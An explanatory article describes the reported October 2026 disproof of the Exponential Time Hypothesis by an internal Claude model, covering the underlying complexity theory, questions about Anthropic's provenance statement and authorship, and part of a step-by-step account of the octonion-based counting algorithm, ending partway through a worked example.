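# Anthropic's disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis by a Claude model, October 2026

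## What the Exponential Time Hypothesis says and what disproving it requires

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is the conjecture that the time any algorithm needs to solve 3-SAT, a kind of true/false puzzle, grows exponentially with the number of variables. The computer scientists Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed it in 1999, and for 27 years it was a standard working assumption in computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems take to solve. Researchers built hundreds of results on it, mostly of the form "if ETH is true, then this other problem has no fast algorithm either".

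ETH is false. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved it, and hours later Anthropic released a second disproof, found by an internal Claude model. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm that, on large enough inputs, runs faster than any algorithm could if ETH were true.

### 3-SAT, #3-SAT and k-SAT

A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions, called clauses, on variables that can each be true or false. A clause mentions at most three variables and asks that at least one of them have a stated value. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, picture the variables as switches and the clauses as rules, and count the solutions of a small puzzle with three switches and two rules. Adding a third rule to their puzzle gives this formula:

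$$(x_1 \text{ or } x_2) \text{ and } (x_2 \text{ or } x_3) \text{ and } (\text{not } x_1 \text{ or not } x_2 \text{ or not } x_3)$$

If $x_2$ is true, the first two clauses hold for any values of the other variables, and the third fails only when $x_1$ and $x_3$ are both true, so three of the four settings with $x_2$ true satisfy the formula. If $x_2$ is false, the first clause forces $x_1$ to be true and the second forces $x_3$ to be true. The third clause holds because $x_2$ is false, so this case adds one more solution. In total, four of the eight settings satisfy the formula.

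3-SAT asks only whether a solution exists, and here the answer is yes. #3-SAT asks how many there are, and here the answer is four. Counting is at least as hard as deciding, since anyone who knows the count knows whether it is zero. Both of the new algorithms count. (Some formulas have no solution at all. A clause on three variables forbids exactly one combination of their values, so a formula with all eight possible clauses on the same three variables forbids everything.)

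Brute force tries all $2^n$ settings of $n$ variables. For $n = 10$ there are 1,024 settings. For $n = 50$ there are about $10^{15}$, and a machine that tests a billion settings a second would need 13 days to try them all. For $n = 100$ there are about $10^{30}$, and the same machine would need about forty trillion years.

In k-SAT, each clause contains at most $k$ variables. 2-SAT has a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning one whose running time stays below a fixed power of the input size, but nobody has found one for 3-SAT. Because 3-SAT is NP-complete, a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. That would prove that P equals NP. The failure of ETH leaves open whether P equals NP, because an algorithm can be faster than ETH allows and still take longer than polynomial time.

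### The exact statements

A running time is subexponential, written $2^{o(n)}$, if its exponent divided by $n$ tends to zero as $n$ grows. Polynomial time qualifies, and so do some slower running times, such as $2^{\sqrt{n}}$. At $n = 100$ the exponent of $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ is 10, a tenth of $n$, and at $n = 1{,}000{,}000$ it is 1,000, a thousandth of $n$. A running time of $2^{n/100}$ does not qualify, because its exponent is always one hundredth of $n$, even though it is smaller than $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ for every $n$ below 10,000. The exponent of the new algorithms does shrink as a share of $n$, but far more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$ does.

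ETH is the hypothesis that there is a single constant $c$ above 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ time. Impagliazzo and Paturi (1999), in *Complexity of k-SAT*, state it in terms of $s_k$, the greatest lower bound of the constants $\delta$ for which some algorithm solves k-SAT in time $2^{\delta n}$. In these terms, ETH is the claim that $s_3$ is above 0. Lowering $\delta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 would give a faster algorithm but would not refute ETH. A refutation has to show that $s_3$ is 0, which means that for every $\delta$ above 0, some algorithm solves 3-SAT in time $2^{\delta n}$.

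The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) states that for every $e$ above 0 there is a $k$ such that no algorithm solves k-SAT in time $2^{(1-e)n}$. If it holds, $s_k$ approaches 1 as $k$ grows, and no algorithm is much faster than brute force when clauses are long. The 1999 paper proved that $s_k$ keeps rising with $k$ if ETH holds, and listed finding evidence that the limit is 1 as an open problem.

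### How far the earlier algorithms had got

In 1990, before ETH, Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt conjectured that satisfiability is about as hard as it could be in terms of the length of the whole input. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) point out in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that this weaker claim is consistent with the new algorithms. Impagliazzo and Paturi, working with Francis Zane, counted variables instead in *Which Problems Have Strongly Exponential Complexity?* (2001, first version 1998). They observed that for one NP-complete problem after another, researchers kept publishing algorithms with running time $2^{cn}$ and a slightly smaller $c$. They asked whether, for each problem, $c$ had a lower bound above zero.

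For 3-SAT the sequence looked like this (the last column leaves out polynomial factors):

| Year | Algorithm | Running time | $c$ in $2^{cn}$ | Steps for $n = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | Brute force | $2^n$ | 1 | $10^{30}$ |
| 1985 | Monien and Speckenmeyer | $1.618^n$ | 0.694 | $8 \times 10^{20}$ |
| 1996 | Schiermeyer | $1.497^n$ | 0.582 | $3 \times 10^{17}$ |
| 1999 | Schöning | $1.3334^n$ | 0.415 | $3 \times 10^{12}$ |
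| 2010 | Hertli, Moser and Scheder | $1.32065^n$ | 0.401 | $1 \times 10^{12}$ |
| 2011 | Hertli | $1.30704^n$ | 0.386 | $4 \times 10^{11}$ |

The 1985 base is the golden ratio (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). Schöning's algorithm takes a random walk through the settings of the variables and restarts if it finds no solution within a number of steps proportional to $n$. The method in the last row is called PPSZ, after its inventors Paturi, Pudlák, Saks and Zane. It processes the variables in random order. If a handful of clauses already forces a variable's value, the algorithm sets it, and otherwise it tosses a coin. Each forced variable saves a factor of two. *A Better Analysis For PPSZ For 3-SAT* (Jiang and Cai, 2026) gives the classical calculation for formulas with exactly one solution. The clauses force each variable with probability at least about $2 - 2\ln 2$,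 or 0.614, and the remaining fraction of variables to guess, about 0.386, gives the exponent. PPSZ had this bound for single-solution formulas in 1998. *3-SAT Faster and Simpler* (Hertli, 2011) extended it to all 3-SAT formulas with a small change to the algorithm.

By then progress had become very slow. *Improving PPSZ for 3-SAT using Critical Variables* (Hertli, Moser and Scheder, 2010) lowered the base from 1.32216 to 1.32153, or to 1.32065 when combined with another group's method. In July 2026 Jiang and Cai improved the guarantee for the original PPSZ algorithm from $1.307031594^n$ to $1.307031578^n$. They remarked that nobody believed a subexponential algorithm existed, but there were two such algorithms three months later.

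### Why researchers believed it

Some of the belief came from this record. Skilled researchers had worked on the problem for decades, and $c$ seemed to be settling around 0.386. The pattern for longer clauses was, if anything, more suggestive. Vyas and Williams (2020), in *Results on a Super Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, observed that backtracking, local search and the polynomial method all save a share of the exponent that shrinks in proportion to $1/k$. That is roughly what one would see if SETH were true, but also if everybody had been using the wrong methods.

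Impagliazzo and Paturi had a better argument, based on the links between 3-SAT and other problems. With Zane, they had shown that a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT would give one for k-SAT with any $k$, for colouring graphs with $k$ colours, for finding large cliques and independent sets, and for a class of similar search problems. Finding one for 3-SAT would therefore mean succeeding on all of these problems, where separate groups of researchers had failed. Impagliazzo and Paturi called this "at least intuitive evidence", which seems fair.

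Nobody had stronger evidence for ETH than the failure of attempts to refute it. The complexity theorist Bill Gasarch wrote down his reasons for believing it in about 2024 and published them after the disproofs, in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). His reasons were that many people had tried and failed to refute it, which he says is not mathematical evidence, and his own opinion. He still called ETH "widely believed". Impagliazzo was more careful than most of the people who used his hypothesis. In a 2012 lecture he put the chance that ETH and SETH were true at about 50%, and said this was why he and Paturi had avoided the word "conjecture".

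### The sparsification lemma

The proof that either all of these problems have subexponential algorithms or none do needed the sparsification lemma, which is also useful for attacking ETH. The lemma deals with formulas that have far more clauses than variables. A 3-SAT formula on 100 variables, for example, can have over a million clauses, because there are 161,700 ways to pick three variables and eight possible clauses on each triple.

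This matters because many constructions in the field introduce new variables for every clause. Suppose one turns a formula with $n$ variables into one with $N = n^3$ variables. An algorithm that takes time $2^{\sqrt{N}}$ is subexponential in $N$, but its running time in terms of $n$ is $2^{n^{1.5}}$, which is worse than brute force. This problem doesn't arise if the number of clauses $m$ is at most a constant times $n$.

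The lemma says that one may always assume this, at a small price. For every $\varepsilon$ above 0 and every $k$ there is a constant $C$ such that any k-SAT formula on $n$ variables is equivalent to a list of at most $2^{\varepsilon n}$ formulas on the same variables, each with at most $Cn$ clauses. A setting satisfies the original exactly when it satisfies at least one formula on the list. The procedure of Impagliazzo and colleagues for making the list is short:

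1. Delete every clause that contains a shorter clause of the formula, since the shorter one already implies it.
2. Look for a large group of equally long clauses that have some part in common, starting with the shortest clauses.
3. Make two copies of the formula. To the first add the common part as a new clause. To the second add what is left of each clause in the group once the common part is gone.
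4. Repeat on both copies until no large group remains.

A formula might contain a hundred clauses of the form ($x$ or $y_i$ or $z_i$), all sharing $x$. Any solution either makes $x$ true or makes all hundred pairs ($y_i$ or $z_i$) true. The first copy replaces the hundred clauses with the single clause $x$. The second replaces them with the hundred pairs, which constrain the solution much more tightly. Both copies are therefore simpler than the original, and together they keep every solution. When the procedure stops, no variable can appear in very many clauses, because otherwise there would still be a large group to split. This gives the bound of $Cn$.

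The hard part is showing that the list stays short, because each split turns one formula into two and repeated splitting could produce $2^n$ formulas or more. Impagliazzo and colleagues consider a single chain of splits from the original formula to a finished one, and prove that the clauses added along it number at most a constant times $n$. Each step that takes the second copy adds many clauses at once, so the number of such steps in a chain is at most a tiny fraction of $n$. Every other step takes the first copy, so the positions of the second-copy steps determine the whole chain, and there are at most $2^{\varepsilon n}$ ways to place them.

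Now suppose that somebody has a $2^{o(n)}$ algorithm for sparse formulas only, and wants to solve all formulas in time $2^{cn}$ for some small $c$. They choose $\varepsilon = c/2$, make the list, and run the algorithm on each of the $2^{cn/2}$ entries. For large $n$ the total stays below $2^{cn}$. To get a single algorithm that is subexponential on everything, they let $\varepsilon$ shrink as $n$ grows, but slowly, because $C$ rises steeply as $\varepsilon$ falls. For counting there is one more thing to take care of, since a solution that satisfies two entries would count twice. Brunner and colleagues use a version of the lemma in which no two entries share a solution, so that the counts simply add up. (In the example, it would do to require that $x$ be false in the second copy.)

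### Why SETH falls with ETH

The lemma also shows why nobody needed a separate disproof of SETH. A long clause can become several short ones with the help of a few new variables. For instance, the clause

$$(x_1 \text{ or } x_2 \text{ or } x_3 \text{ or } x_4 \text{ or } x_5)$$

has a solution exactly when these three clauses have one together:

$$(x_1 \text{ or } x_2 \text{ or } y_1), \quad (\text{not } y_1 \text{ or } x_3 \text{ or } y_2), \quad (\text{not } y_2 \text{ or } x_4 \text{ or } x_5)$$

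If all five $x$ variables are false, the first clause forces $y_1$ to be true, the second then forces $y_2$ to be true, and the third is false. If at least one $x$ variable is true, some choice of $y_1$ and $y_2$ satisfies all three clauses.

We can solve a k-SAT formula by first sparsifying it and then breaking up the clauses in this way. Each formula on the list had at most $Cn$ clauses, so it gains at most about $kCn$ new variables, which is still proportional to $n$ because $k$ and $C$ are constants. A subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT therefore solves k-SAT in time $2^{cn}$ for every $k$ and every $c$ above 0, so every $s_k$ is zero. SETH is therefore false, since it requires $s_k$ to approach 1 as $k$ grows. With $e = 1/2$, for example, SETH implies that there is a clause length at which k-SAT cannot be solved in time $2^{n/2}$, but no such clause length exists.

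Lance Fortnow draws the same conclusion in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). He warns that although the many results that assume ETH have lost their premise, their conclusions may still be correct.

### What a disproof has to supply

A disproof of ETH is a single algorithm that correctly decides every 3-SAT formula and provably runs in $2^{o(n)}$ time, up to a factor polynomial in the length of the formula.

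Disproving ETH does not strictly require a single algorithm. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, separates the original ETH from a "uniform" version, which says only that no single algorithm achieves $2^{o(n)}$. A separate algorithm for each $c$ would refute the original, even if nobody knew how to combine them into one. A single $2^{o(n)}$ algorithm refutes both versions. It must also be deterministic, as Anthropic's is, because Molter states ETH for deterministic algorithms. Schöning's algorithm and PPSZ are randomized, and a randomized algorithm with a subexponential running time would have been a major result but would not have refuted ETH as Molter states it.

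Disproving ETH requires an algorithm that meets the time bound on every formula. Commercial SAT solvers often solve very large formulas quickly, but ETH concerns the worst case, so a candidate algorithm fails if it is too slow on even one family of formulas. The running time also needs a proof, because experiments can't cover every formula. Impagliazzo and Paturi mentioned experiments in which a standard search method took about $2^{n/17}$ time on the hardest 3-SAT formulas tested. That is far better than anything in the table above, but it had no bearing on ETH, because nobody had proved it for all formulas and because $n/17$ is still a fixed fraction of $n$.

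An algorithm that refutes ETH need not be practical. ETH concerns how running time grows as $n$ tends to infinity, so such an algorithm could still be slower than brute force on every formula anyone will ever write down.

### What Lean does

Both companies published their proofs together with a version in Lean, which is software that checks mathematical proofs mechanically. A person or a model writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, where every term has an exact definition and the steps are far smaller than a journal would print. Lean accepts the proof only if each step follows by its rules from what came before, so it rejects gaps that a tired referee might let through. It cannot check whether the formal statement means the same as the theorem printed in the paper. People still have to do that, as *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular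 AI, 2026) points out. A mismatch is a real risk for a theorem about running time, because the formal statement has to include a machine model, which is a mathematical definition of the computer whose steps are counted. If a careless definition let that computer do an enormous calculation in one step, Lean would accept a valid proof of something trivial.

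## What Anthropic released and how the result was found

Anthropic published a paper, a folder of Lean files with a README, and a listing on the preprint site Hexagon. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted the news. Readers willing to take the time can check the algorithm using the paper and the Lean files. How a Claude model found it is much harder to check, because the main source is a three-sentence note by Anthropic.

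### The paper, the files and the post

*A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* presents the algorithm and the proof that it meets the time bound. It has 92 references. Several are to work on ETH, SETH and older satisfiability algorithms. Others concern tensors, which are tables of numbers with any number of dimensions, and the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. Anthropic also counted more than 800 papers that assume ETH or a stronger hypothesis, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026).

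The Lean files are on GitHub in a public repository called formal-math, in a folder named "eth" that also contains the README and a copy of the paper. Anthropic can change these files at any time. When Lance Fortnow wrote about the result on Computational Complexity, he linked to a fixed snapshot whose identifier begins with 16a5ce4. The Russian science magazine N+1 used the same snapshot in a news item on 27 October by Самойлова (2026), *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени*. The snapshot shows what Anthropic published that week, and the current files may differ.

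Hexagon is a repository for research papers in mathematics and theoretical computer science. It does not peer-review them. Software screens every deposit and, while the site is in beta, a human moderator also looks at it before it appears, but Hexagon warns that acceptance is not a judgment of correctness, quality or novelty. The listing is therefore not evidence that the proof is correct. It is useful mainly because it includes a time stamp, two labels and Anthropic's provenance statement, which a PDF alone would not have.

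Alpöge, who works at Anthropic and Harvard, had announced an earlier result in a post. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that he used Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old conjecture about when a map built from polynomials can be undone. He announced it on X with the words "hello there the jacobian conjecture is false", and several independent mathematicians then verified the counterexample.

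### 26 or 27 October

Hexagon dates the paper 27 October, while Novaknown and others put Anthropic's release on 26 October. The difference comes from time zones. The listing is stamped 05:12 UTC on 27 October, which was 10:12 p.m. on 26 October at Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco.

OpenAI had announced its own disproof earlier on the 26th. Anthropic knew of it before finishing the provenance statement, which ends with a sentence about OpenAI's claim. Anthropic published within hours of OpenAI's announcement, ten days after the Claude model found the algorithm. This suggests that the announcement at least hastened the release, although Anthropic gives no reason for the timing in the statement.

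### The provenance statement

According to the statement, an internal Claude research model found the core algorithm on 16 October "with 14M output tokens and no human input". Anthropic researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation, producing the paper. Whether the proof is correct does not depend on how it was found. The statement does matter for judging how capable the model is, but its wording leaves much unclear.

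The term "core algorithm" is one example, because Anthropic does not specify how much of the published algorithm the model had on 16 October. The published version is deterministic, counts solutions as well as detecting them, and has a proven bound on its running time. If the model already had a complete algorithm with a proof, the next ten days went into checking and writing. But it may have had only a slower or randomized version, or an idea without a full analysis, in which case some of the mathematics came later and "no human input" may not cover it. A complete proof seems more likely, because people do not usually call an algorithm "found" before they know that it works.

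"No human input" cannot be literally true, because somebody at Anthropic must have started the model and given it something to do. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, lists what a person may contribute to an AI-generated proof: choosing the problem, designing the prompts, guiding the exploration and selecting the final argument. Anthropic most plausibly meant that nobody guided the model while it was working, for example by suggesting a method or pointing out a mistake. In its statement, Anthropic did not say who chose the problem, what the prompt was, or whether anybody picked this argument out of several. Some press coverage omitted these distinctions. 凤凰网's Chinese news report *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪* (2026) changed the phrase to "zero human intervention" and presented it as the most frightening part of the story.

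The missing prompt matters more here than it would for most problems, because most researchers believed ETH and hardly anyone was looking for a subexponential algorithm. A prompt such as "find a $2^{o(n)}$ algorithm for 3-SAT" would have given the model a large hint about which side of the question to work on. The result would be more impressive if the model was only asked whether ETH was true, because it would then have gone against nearly all of the literature without being directed to.

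Anthropic's earlier projects show that urging from a person can affect a model's results. In July 2026 the company published the prompts its researchers had used to find weaknesses in cryptographic systems. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced some of them verbatim. In one, the researcher complained that "the models tend to think it is impossible to solve" and so do not try.

Anthropic described something similar in August, when an unreleased version of Claude improved a bound connected with the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, then still unproved, is that all the important points where a function called the zeta function equals zero lie on a single line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of them, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked it to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis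 itself. Claude tried 650 ideas and none of them worked. Sumner told it to try again, and after that he mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself". Anthropic thought this had helped Claude overcome its initial scepticism. If the company means "no human input" strictly, the model that disproved ETH did not receive even this encouragement.

In the ETH statement, Anthropic identifies the model only as an internal research model, so outsiders cannot repeat the run. Anthropic also does not compare the model with any released version of Claude, which leaves outsiders with little idea whether a model they can use would manage the same. A month earlier, mathematicians had asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. The request appears in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations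 informed by more than 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians.

Anthropic also left out the number of failed attempts, which may be the most serious gap for judging the model. If Anthropic gave the model one famous open problem and the model solved it, we would expect it to solve many others. If Anthropic instead gave it 400 open problems, with 14 million tokens for each, and it solved only ETH, the provenance statement could be identical, but the model would be much less reliable and the discovery would have taken 5.6 billion tokens in total. OpenAI left out the same number in August, when it released solutions to ten long-standing problems and put the cost of each at under $2,000. Willison (2026) noted at the time that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

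### 14 million tokens beside Anthropic's other projects

Output tokens are the pieces of text a model writes, normally including the reasoning it does before it answers. At the usual rate of about three English words to four tokens, 14 million tokens would be about ten million words, or a hundred long novels. Mathematical notation uses more tokens per word, so the actual word count is probably lower. Fourteen million tokens is not much for one of Anthropic's research projects in 2026.

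Anthropic has given token counts for the zeta-function result and for its computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It says Claude agents spent 11 days in August translating a known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. In the table, "not given" means that the provenance statement does not contain the information.

| | ETH | Zeta function | Fermat's Last Theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 14 million | 31 million | about 6 billion |
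| Product | a new algorithm | a new bound | 13 million lines of Lean for a known theorem |
| Model | internal research model | unreleased research version | internal, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Agents | not given | about 60 subagents | dozens |
| Human input | "no human input" | prompts and encouragement | occasional high-level instructions |
| Failures | not given | 650 ideas | early attempts in which agents lost track of the project |

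On these figures, the ETH algorithm took less than half as many tokens as the zeta-function bound, and the Fermat proof took about 430 times as many as the ETH algorithm. The comparison is rough, partly because the three projects involved different kinds of work. Most of the work on Fermat's Last Theorem was spelling out, in steps small enough for Lean, an argument that mathematicians had understood since the 1990s. Claude proved 29,500 intermediate theorems that ended up in the final proof, so the high token count reflects the length of the job more than its difficulty. A new algorithm can depend on one good idea, which a model may find early or late.

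The counts also cover different stages of the work. The 31 million tokens for the zeta function cover both of Claude's sessions, including the one in which all 650 ideas failed. The 14 million for ETH cover the discovery of the core algorithm, and Anthropic does not specify whether they include earlier failed attempts. They probably exclude writing the paper. It is less clear whether they exclude the Lean proof, because Anthropic mentioned in its account of the Fermat project that Claude had often formalized new results while still proving them, and appeared to use the partial proofs to test its ideas.

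Nobody can convert 14 million tokens into a sum of money or an amount of computing without knowing which model disproved ETH, because a stronger model may need fewer tokens for the same problem and each token may cost more to produce. With the tokens it used on Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic could have made more than 400 attempts of this size on open problems. It therefore had the resources for many failed attempts that it didn't report, though that isn't evidence that it made them.

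Anthropic disclosed much more about the two earlier projects. It published the zeta-function result with detailed transcripts and Claude's own explanation of how it had arrived at the bound. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* covers the other project, with a day-by-day timeline and verbatim excerpts from the model's reasoning. Similar material for the ETH run would answer most of the questions above, including those about the prompt.

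### Who counts as the author

The disproof is credited to Anthropic in some places and to Claude in others. Hexagon lists the paper as "Contributed by Anthropic" and gives Anthropic as the author in the data that citation software reads, so most automatic citations will credit the company. In the abstract on the same page, Anthropic credits the discovery to an internal research Claude model. According to 凤凰网, the paper's only named author is Claude. The provenance statement doesn't name the researchers who worked on the presentation, and calls them "Anthropic researchers".

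Mathematics papers do not normally have a company or a model as their author. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow at the Université du Québec à Montréal, called it "highly unusual" for a company to be the author in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He was writing about 722 articles that OpenAI had released under its own name on 6 October, but the remark also fits Hexagon's record for Anthropic's paper. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* describes the norm that a paper's authors should understand its argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. Significant results also normally bring invitations to speak, where colleagues can question the author. A named researcher can do all of this. Anthropic can take responsibility as a company, but readers have no named person to contact if they cannot follow a lemma.

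Hexagon partly remedies this by labelling each paper according to how its text was produced and how much of it people understand. Anthropic's paper is labelled "Primarily AI-generated text" and "Human understanding: some parts". By comparison, a four-page paper on projection geometry posted there on 10 November is labelled "Primarily human-written text" and "Human understanding: all parts". The labels presumably come from whoever deposits the paper, and they don't indicate whether a proof is correct. They do clarify the second sentence of the provenance statement by showing that, although Anthropic's researchers improved the presentation, the text remained mostly Claude's and the company did not claim that anyone understood the whole argument.

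Before Anthropic announced the zeta-function result in August, Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman had studied Claude's proof, and two outside specialists, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, had examined the paper at short notice. The company also published an informal note for experts with a more concise version of the proof. For the ETH result, by contrast, Anthropic appointed no outside reviewers, according to Novaknown. It published that result while its own label still read "some parts".

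## How Claude's algorithm works, step by step

Claude's algorithm never looks for a solution. It turns the formula into one enormous sum whose value is the number of satisfying settings, and evaluates that sum without adding up all its terms. The stages are:

1. Sparsify. A formula on $n$ variables goes in, and a list of formulas comes out in which no variable occurs in more than a fixed number of clauses.
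2. Turn each formula on the list into a network of tables that share bits.
3. Group the tables until every pair shares the same number of bits.
4. Arrange the tables in a square grid, rewrite the network as a signed sum of simpler networks, and merge the rows or the columns of each. The resulting networks have far fewer tables, and the algorithm repeats stages 3 and 4 on them.
5. Evaluate the smallest networks by brute force and add up the results. The total is the number of solutions.

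The saving over brute force comes from stage 4. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026), written with two released Claude models, restates Anthropic's recursion with explicit constants. The central step is simple enough to check by hand.

### From clauses to shared bits

Suppose for now that the formula is already sparse. The algorithm gives every occurrence of a variable its own copy and adds equality tests between the copies. A variable that appears in five clauses has five copies and four tests, each comparing one copy with the next. The algorithm then divides the clauses into clusters and gives each cluster a table. For every combination of values of the cluster's copies, the table contains a 1 if those values satisfy all the cluster's clauses and a 0 otherwise.

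If we pick values for all the copies and multiply the table entries and the tests together, the product is 1 when the copies agree and every clause holds, and 0 in all other cases. Adding up the products over all possible values therefore counts the satisfying settings. (A variable that appears in no clause doubles the count.)

Each equality test between two clusters amounts to one bit that they share. If every clause has three variables and every variable appears somewhere, there are $3m$ copies and $3m - n$ tests. With as many clauses as variables, that makes $2n$ bits. At this stage, trying all their values would take $2^{2n}$ steps, which is more than trying all $2^n$ assignments of the original variables.

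Physicists and computer scientists call tables joined by shared indices a tensor network, and they call working out the sum "contracting" it. Claude's algorithm reduces everything to one kind of network, which Majdoddin calls a clique sum. It has $K$ tables $W_1, \dots, W_K$, and every pair of tables shares a string of $\lambda$ bits:

$$Z = \sum_{\text{all shared strings}} \; \prod_{v=1}^{K} W_v(\text{the strings at } v)$$

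This sum no longer refers to 3-SAT, and the tables may contain any integers. Let $S$ be the total number of shared bits, which is about $K^2\lambda/2$. Brute force takes about $2^S$ steps. If an algorithm takes $2^{eS}$ steps, call $e$ its exponent per shared bit. This route refutes ETH only if $e$ tends to zero as $K$ grows.

### Why ordinary merging fails

The usual way to contract a network is to merge its tables. Merging two tables means multiplying them and summing over the bits they share, which leaves one table that depends only on the bits shared with other tables. A contraction tree is a fixed plan for merging tables until a single number remains. At some point in any such plan, a merged table covers between one third and two thirds of the original $K$ tables. At least $2K^2/9$ of the roughly $K^2/2$ pairs then connect it to the rest, so it has at least about $2^{4S/9}$ entries,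 and $e$ stays at 4/9 or more however large $K$ is.

Another method uses tensor rank. It writes the whole sum as a sum of products with one factor for each table, and the rank is the smallest number of products needed. Splitting the tables into two halves shows that the rank is at least about $2^{S/2}$, so $e$ is at least 1/2. The literature on tensor rank and contraction trees is therefore relevant to the result mainly as a source of alternative methods, neither of which could have refuted ETH through clique sums.

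Claude's algorithm arranges $g^2$ tables in a $g \times g$ grid and merges either all the rows or all the columns. Merging rows removes the bits that tables in the same row share, and merging columns does the same for columns. But two tables in different rows and different columns still share their bits after either merge. These diagonal pairs make up a fraction $(g-1)/(g+1)$ of all pairs, which is a third in a $2 \times 2$ grid and 98% in a $100 \times 100$ grid. Merging alone therefore saves almost nothing on a large grid, so the algorithm also has to reduce the overhead from diagonal pairs.

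Diagonals come in crossing pairs. Any two rows and two columns meet in four tables, with $A$ and $B$ at the top and $C$ and $D$ below them. One diagonal joins $A$ to $D$ and the other joins $B$ to $C$. Write $a$ and $d$ for the copies of the first diagonal's string at $A$ and $D$, and $b$ and $c$ for the copies of the second diagonal's string at $B$ and $C$. The crossing is the product of two equality tests,

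$$[a = d]\,[b = c],$$

where a bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if it is false. After a merge of rows, the top has to share both $a$ and $b$ with the bottom, which takes $2\lambda$ bits. A merge of columns also takes $2\lambda$ bits, for $a$ and $c$. The two directions together cost $4\lambda$, and the algorithm needs to get this total down.

### What the octonions are for

The octonions are a number system with eight units, in the way that the complex numbers have two, 1 and $i$. We can label the units with three-bit strings so that the product of two units is always a third unit, possibly with a minus sign:

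$$e_p\, e_q = \sigma(p,q)\; e_{p \oplus q}$$

Here $p \oplus q$ adds the strings bit by bit without carrying, and $\sigma(p,q)$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The algorithm never multiplies octonions. It only uses this table of signs, in a lemma about three-bit strings that Majdoddin quotes from Anthropic's paper:

$$2\,[a=d]\,[b=c] = \text{Row} + \text{Col}$$

$$\text{Row} = [a \oplus b \oplus c \oplus d = 0]\;\sigma(a,b)\,\sigma(d,c)$$

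$$\text{Col} = [a \oplus b \oplus c \oplus d = 0]\;\sigma(a,c)\,\sigma(d,b)$$

If $a = d$ and $b = c$, Row and Col are each a sign multiplied by itself, so both are 1 and their sum is 2. If the four strings do not add up to zero, both are 0. In the remaining case, $a$ differs from $d$ by some nonzero string and $b$ differs from $c$ by the same string, so Row and Col have opposite signs and cancel. This cancellation relies on the octonions. The length of a product of two octonions is the product of their lengths, and when both sides of that equation are squared and multiplied out, the unwanted terms have to cancel in exactly these pairs. The Danish mathematician Ferdinand Degen published the underlying formula, the eight-square identity, in 1818.

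With Row, the two sides of a merge of rows have to share only the three-bit string $a \oplus b$, instead of six bits, because the sign $\sigma(a,b)$ depends only on the top tables and $\sigma(d,c)$ only on the bottom ones. Col likewise takes three bits for a merge of columns. Row still takes six bits for a merge of columns, as does Col for a merge of rows.

### A formula worked by hand

The identity also works for one-bit strings if we pad them with two zeros. This leaves only two units, which behave like 1 and $i$. Since $i^2 = -1$, the sign $\sigma(p,q)$ is $-1$ when both bits are 1 and $+1$ otherwise.

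Take these four clauses on six variables:

- $A$: $x_1$ or $x_3$ or $x_5$
- $B$: not $x_1$ or $x_4$ or $x_6$
- $C$: $x_2$ or $x_3$ or $x_6$
- $D$: $x_2$ or $x_4$ or $x_5$

Every two clauses share exactly one variable, so this is a clique sum with $K = 4$ and $\lambda = 1$. If $A$ and $B$ are in the top row and $C$ and $D$ are in the bottom row, the diagonals represent $x_5$ and $x_6$.

We first count the solutions directly. There are 64 settings, and each of the four clauses rules out eight, so we subtract 32. This subtracts settings that violate two clauses twice. $A$ and $B$ cannot both fail, because one contains $x_1$ and the other contains its negation, but each of the other five pairs fails for two settings, so we add back 10. Finally, $A$, $C$ and $D$ all fail for one setting, and $B$, $C$ and $D$ all fail for another, so we subtract 2. The count is $64 - 32 + 10 - 2 = 40$.

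The algorithm should get the same number. Start with Row and merge the rows. For given values of $x_3$, $x_4$, $a$ and $b$, the merged top table counts the values of $x_1$ that satisfy both $A$ and $B$. If $x_1$ is true, $A$ holds and $B$ needs $x_4$ or $b$. If $x_1$ is false, $B$ holds and $A$ needs $x_3$ or $a$. This gives

$$\text{Top} = [x_3 \text{ or } a] + [x_4 \text{ or } b], \qquad \text{Bottom} = 1 + [x_3 \text{ or } c]\,[x_4 \text{ or } d].$$

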